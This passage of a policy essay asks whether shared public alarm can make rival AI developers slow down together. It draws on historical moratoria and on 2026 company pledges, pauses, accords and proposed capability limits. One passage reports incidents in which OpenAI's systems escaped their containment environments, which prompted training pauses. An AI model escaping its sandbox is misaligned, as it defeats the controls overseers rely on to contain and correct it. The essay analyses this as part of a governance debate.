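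Nobody knew how dangerous these experiments were, but as far as anyone has discovered, every laboratory observed the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to each experiment's risk.

This is the earlier case that best supports von Wendt. The letter was a public signal that reached nearly everyone who could do the work. Ambitious rivals held back in response, even though they disagreed about the danger and one of them might have made an important discovery first by ignoring the letter.

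But the scientists gave up only about seven months of some experiments, and they knew a conference was coming. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and many of them depended on the same public funders. Berg's letter also asked the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines. It issued them in 1976, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants. The moratorium therefore began without enforcement but helped bring it about.

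In 1977, while several groups were racing to clone the gene for insulin, a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the funder had not yet certified under the new rules. The scientists said they destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier. AI companies would face a similar but stronger temptation, and for much longer, since Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose might have to last for decades.

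### Edited embryos

A norm against making babies from edited embryos held for only about three years. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that making such babies would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had tried to edit to make them resistant to HIV.

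The summit's position was well known in the field, so ignorance of the norm was not the problem. Several American scientists knew something of the plan beforehand, and some objected in private, but none raised a public alarm. Many other laboratories could have carried out the same plan, since the tools are cheap and fertility clinics already handle embryos. Most scientists gave up little except fame by holding back, because couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease by having their embryos screened.

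He Jiankui apparently hoped for admiration, but scientists around the world condemned his experiment, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. More than 70 countries had prohibited the practice by 2020.

This case does not meet von Wendt's standard, that the number of people both willing and able must be "precisely zero". It is more encouraging evidence that a norm can survive a breach, because nobody else announced such a birth for years afterwards, though it is hard to say how much was due to disapproval and how much to the prison sentence. For AI, the norm's recovery would be little comfort if the first breach caused the catastrophe. The scientists who knew also kept silent, which is a reason not to rely on colleagues to report a secret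 project.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. The scientists feared that such a bacterium could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create one without strong new evidence that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work.

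Some of the authors had been working towards such a cell themselves. Learning about the danger was enough to make Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, give up her own project, without any law or threat.

Researchers gave up little by agreeing not to create mirror bacteria, though, and AI developers would be giving up far more. Researchers can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines, and nobody expects to make much money from a whole mirror bacterium. If creating one were worth 1 to its maker and a catastrophe were worth −1,000, restraint would be the better choice once the chance of catastrophe exceeded 0.1%.

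The norm has also never been tested on a laboratory close to making a mirror bacterium, which the scientists estimated was at least a decade away. Some researchers already disagree about which earlier steps to give up, such as making a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to build proteins. The case does suggest that it helps to agree before careers and companies depend on a dangerous technology, though it is rather late to do that for AI.

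### Nuclear weapons

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This restraint is the longest-lasting of the four cases and has involved the highest stakes, but for most of that time another country could have punished a nuclear attack. Nobody could have answered an American nuclear attack in kind until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. In later decades, the two countries each kept enough weapons on submarines and elsewhere to retaliate after any attack, and both understood this well. Harack and colleagues remark that the established way to prove that you have nuclear weapons is to detonate one.

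Fear of retaliation may not fully explain why states have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. The United States lost the war in Vietnam without using them, although its enemy had none, and some scholars credit a taboo against using them. American leaders also feared how the Soviet Union and China might respond, and doubted that the weapons would be very effective in that war. The taboo may have helped, but it has rarely, if ever, had to restrain a nuclear power that could expect total victory from striking first.

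Countries have shown much less restraint about building nuclear weapons than about using them. Nine now have them, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and countries suspected of cheating have faced sanctions. Harack and colleagues write that, on a pessimistic reading of this history, countries have never significantly restrained a strategically important military technology that had no substitute. They think a more balanced reading is that such technologies sometimes led governments to consider arrangements that would otherwise have been unthinkable.

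Hunter Ash argues that building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. If so, the relevant comparison for AI is building a weapon, and any threat would have to work before the superintelligence is built. Harack and colleagues quote Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that a country close to having an irresistible weapon for surprise attacks "may have reason to forswear it unilaterally", because a desperate enemy might otherwise attack first. But giving up the weapon would protect the country only if its enemy could see that it had done so, and Schelling added the condition "if there is any possible way to do so".

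## What AI developers did once the danger was acknowledged in public

In April 2026, Katja Grace asked what was stopping Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all call AI a huge risk, from agreeing to pause together. In OpenAI's 2023 *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two colleagues had suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast their best systems improved, though they thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult.

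In the second half of 2026, the leaders of these companies publicly said much of what von Wendt wanted them to know about each other. The period from July to early December is therefore the closest we have so far to a real test of his argument, but it is an imperfect one. He imagined leaders who all knew that racing would probably end in disaster, whereas Amodei's and Musk's estimates start at 10%. The record is also short, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved if their leaders had kept quiet.

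Public alarm doesn't reliably predict restraint, so the table sorts the main responses into four kinds. A belief is an opinion about the danger or about what should happen. A conditional offer is a promise to hold back if rivals or governments meet certain conditions. A commitment is a promise that doesn't depend on what others do, and an action is something a company has already done.

| Step in 2026 | Kind | Who could check it | Cost to the companies |
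| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July: staff sign a statement | Belief, with a request to the government | Anyone can read the names | Very little |
| August and September: OpenAI pauses some training | Action | Outsiders mostly had OpenAI's word | Lost time |
| 12 September: Amodei promises to admit outside evaluators | Commitment, and later an action | The evaluators | Some secrecy and staff time |
| 12 September: Amodei proposes limits on the pace of progress | Conditional offer | Nobody yet | Nothing until others agree |
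| 12 September: Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse Amodei | Belief, plus Altman's commitment to admit evaluators | Only the part about evaluators | Little |
| 29 September: six companies sign a White House accord | Joint commitment | Auditors who work with the companies | Little so far |
| November: Amodei outlines a law | Request to the government, with some voluntary steps | Partly, through the evaluators | Depends on the law |
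| 22 November: OpenAI publishes training figures | Action | Hard for outsiders | Rivals learn how far it has got |
| 30 November: OpenAI proposes limits on capability | Conditional offer | OpenAI named no checker | Nothing until there is a limit |
| 4 December: Anthropic publishes its own figures | Action | Hard for outsiders | Rivals learn how far it has got |

### The July statement

The website of the staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories, though other counts differ slightly. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a reason for signing that closely resembles von Wendt's argument. He thought the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and hoped that the companies would start designing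 such mechanisms before the government got involved.

The letter's public list of names lets each company see that its rivals' senior staff are worried, and that the rivals know the same about its own staff. But the signatories also wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A reader at a rival company learns that Gao fears the race and expects it to continue. The letter therefore spread knowledge of the danger without giving anyone a reason to expect restraint, and its signatories could not bind their employers.

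### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the company also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and later said this came "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped the environments meant to contain them.

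These pauses are the only steps in the table in which a company stopped doing something it wanted to do. OpenAI didn't wait for its rivals to stop first. It had reasons to stop regardless of what they did, since further accidents could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits and regulation. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a company will hold back when its own system has just misbehaved, but hardly any evidence that it will hold back because it expects others to.

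The pauses are in one respect more encouraging than von Wendt's argument requires. In the basic version of the running example, a developer that knows its rival is building always does better by building too. OpenAI still stopped some of its work, probably because a short pause gives up only a little of a lead, whereas in the example, stopping means certain defeat.

The pauses were partial, though. On 3 September, sixteen days after Heath's report, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI had presumably finished most of Astra's training before the August pause, so the release does not contradict the pause. Three days after the release, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi, Mills and Fried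 (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, describe both events and conclude that AI leaders increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own.

### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei had argued in January that a halt by companies in democracies would only let authoritarian countries carry on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for now wanting a slower pace. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the more serious of OpenAI's incidents. Amodei wanted every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

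Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 a pause made little sense to him because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

The plan has three steps, and the only one Anthropic promised to take by itself is the first. It would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says this includes offices, access badges and company laptops. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

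According to Berkowitz, Amodei published at 10 a.m., and an hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, replied that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the industry needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through".

By that evening, the heads of four rival companies had common knowledge, or something close to it, that all of them favoured a slower pace. None of them had announced how much their own company would slow down, or when, so even a chief executive who believed the other three's posts couldn't work out what their companies would do next.

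The promise about evaluators was more informative than the endorsements. Suppose a company that puts the danger at 20% is 40% sure its rival will hold back, just short of the 44% it needs. If companies that mean to hold back are twice as likely to let evaluators in as companies that don't, seeing the rival let them in raises the company's confidence to 57%. A post that both kinds of company are equally likely to write leaves it at 40%. Altman called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with some.

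Evaluators would also help to carry out any later agreement, since they could tell rivals whether a company was complying. But companies admit evaluators voluntarily and can presumably also ask them to leave, which they would be most tempted to do just before breaking the agreement.

### A public pledge that left out speed

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked the United States to lead work on shared international standards. The first goal the company listed for itself was to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself. OpenAI hopes such a system will help with alignment, but it would also speed up AI's self-improvement, which Amodei had just named as a reason to slow down.

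Eight days later, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia joined President Trump at the White House to announce the Accord on Super Intelligence. The occasion was very well suited to creating common knowledge because all the signatories were in one place, the text was a single page, and the world's press was outside. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the document "morally binding" and that its terms amounted to pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

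The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their AI systems work as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into other systems. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. None of the reported terms limits how fast companies may develop AI.

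Companies can cite the accord, as Altman did in November when he backed limits on capability and pointed out that the companies had agreed in it to establish standards and best practices for safety. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", whereas Sacks, now advising Trump on AI, treated it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Six companies can sign the same accord with different ideas of what it commits them to, which is a weakness if each is supposed to use it to predict what the others will do.

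*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also cap the speed at which AI can improve itself and set a slower pace for the frontier generally. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

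In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He believes that AI can be built safely and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do. In the basic running example, a developer has no selfish reason to keep such a promise while a rival races, so Anthropic would have to keep it out of conscience or because it expected one more unsafe system to add to the danger. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell when the condition had been met, because it concerns what the company's leaders believe.

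### What to measure

Companies that want to limit their progress together need a way to measure it. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text after pretraining. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict text. They then train it further to solve problems and behave well, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

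The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing blindly among four options. If the probability rises to one half, the loss falls to 0.69 and the perplexity to 2.

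Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. OpenAI published its own figures at the same time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. (Perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these must be losses.) Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". That is a real drawback, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing where competitors stand can also make a race more dangerous.

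On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that "this is a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

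Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises two objections to perplexity as a measure. Perplexity misses everything that happens after pretraining, and scores from different companies are hard to compare because companies use different data and divide text into pieces differently. As an example of the first problem, OpenAI's pretraining figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. A limit on perplexity set in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

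In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast AI would still progress under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a gain that now takes a year would take about 23 months under a cap, or between 16 and 34 months across the range. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and companies would surely put more effort into the later stages of training if a cap restricted the first stage. Still, halving the speed of progress would be a large achievement compared with everything else in 2026.

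Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. These criticisms are fair, and they matter because an agreed limit works only if everyone can see when somebody exceeds it. Computing power, the main alternative, does not reflect gains in efficiency, which allow a company to build a better model with the same chips. A METR researcher quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase* prefers perplexity because it does reflect them.

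Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, "responding in kind", twelve days after OpenAI published its own. The blog had called on Anthropic to do so four days earlier. This is the clearest case in 2026 of one company making a sacrifice and a rival matching it, and no authority required either to do it. Rivals can build trust through small exchanges like this before trying anything riskier. But the companies exchanged only information, and both could go on training at full speed.

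### Releases after the promises

The companies kept releasing better models throughout the autumn. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October, a month after the four endorsements. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November as well.

Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gives an idea of how much changed in those weeks. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September, scored about 21%.

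OpenAI's figures also show that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, according to METR's calculation in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*.

The shared alarm produced no visible slowdown within three months, but this does not prove that the leaders were insincere in September. Most of the acceleration came before 12 September, and companies had probably begun training the autumn's models by then. Pacing in Amodei's sense also permits releases if the company has taken enough time over safety. The models might have arrived even sooner without the warnings.

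### Competition law

On 18 September, six days after the four endorsements, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

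The suit is awkward for von Wendt because the subscribers treat the kind of public exchange that creates common knowledge as evidence of an offence. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, but allows them to reach the same decision independently. Restraint that rests only on shared understanding is therefore legally safer than an agreement. But developers near the threshold need to be quite sure of what the others will do, and the more precisely they tell each other their plans and conditions, the more their statements resemble an agreement.

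Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published experts' views on whether an exemption was needed in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance might be enough if it told companies which conversations are legally safe.

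Fear of antitrust law may well have kept the companies from specifying a joint limit. It explains much less about what each company did alone, because no company needs a waiver to slow its own work, let in outside evaluators or publish its figures.

### China and the White House

The Trump administration objected to a slowdown mostly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a similar fatalism inside the industry, where people believe that if someone can invent the technology, someone eventually will. Von Wendt feared that this belief could be self-fulfilling.

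Amodei partly agrees with Bessent. He accepts that if companies in democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. A lead of some months is a good reason not to stop indefinitely, but it leaves room for a delay of weeks or a few months. The companies announced no joint delay of even that length. Amodei also thinks the United States and China could agree to slow recursive self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" because neither would give up much strategic advantage. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

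After President Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Within days, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said there was agreement that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks mentions this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

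China had earlier dismissed the companies' proposals as a "Cold War tactic", so these announcements go further than might have been expected. But the governments gave different accounts of the meeting, and almost any developer could claim to have "human control" already. The hotline is the only practical mechanism announced. It could warn each country of the other's accidents, but it would not reveal how fast the other was developing AI.

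White House opposition mattered for the American companies even apart from China, because Amodei's second step needs government support. By contrast, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken a few days after the four endorsements, 55% of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

### Investors

Part of the answer to Grace's question may be that the four men have less freedom than they appear to. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run organisations that other people fund, and might soon lose their positions if they gave up the race. Hassabis also answers to a parent company.

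Martin argues that the markets give even leaders who sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the September statements. Spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027, so a slowdown might affect people far beyond the industry. This would also make a government reluctant to impose one.

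Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The sacrifice was limited, since Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic kept preparing its own share sale. Its leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so rivals can infer little from the warning about what Anthropic will do, though it does show that investors can read such a warning and still want the shares.

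### The charge of seeking favourable rules

By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a lasting slowdown, so both had failed the test that Sacks set them in September.

A company's failure to slow down alone doesn't prove that it was only seeking favourable rules. A company in an assurance game that honestly wanted everyone to slow down, but doubted its rivals, wouldn't slow down alone either. Martin writes that the companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a company that would slow down if given that assurance is in an assurance game instead.

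The companies' lobbying would be better evidence. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained in September of "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. If a company asks for binding limits in public and works against them in private, the charge is probably right. Political donations are harder to interpret. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, whose administration has largely resisted binding rules for AI. The donation is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders were buying regulation, but it came too early to be much evidence about the proposals of 2026.

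Self-interest might also show in the details of a proposal. A company could favour a measure that leaves it room to grow, or safety rules that small competitors can't afford. Embedded evaluators and published loss curves don't obviously give the largest companies such an advantage, since those companies bear most of the burden.

### Asking governments for help

The companies' staff, Amodei and OpenAI all asked for government help, although they already knew that their rivals were worried. These requests are evidence against the most hopeful version of von Wendt's argument, because the companies would not have needed to ask if shared understanding had been enough.

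Much of what the companies wanted, such as permission to talk, common measurements and outside evaluators, would help them trust each other without punishing anyone, so the companies' actions don't show that only penalties would work. Amodei's legal speed limits go further and would amount to enforcement.

The companies' requests for a law also don't show whether they would keep a voluntary agreement if their rivals did. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might want a law because it doubts its rivals, while one that puts it at 5% might want the same law because it would break a voluntary agreement itself and expects others to do the same. Asking for a law also carried little risk while the White House opposed binding rules, since a company was unlikely to have to obey one soon.

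Stanciuc reports that Altman said at a conference in the autumn that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. Yet in November he and Brockman argued that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. The two positions are compatible if a company has a duty to the public to take certain precautions whatever its rivals do, but to slow down only when they do too. OpenAI has not published which measures it would take regardless of its rivals.
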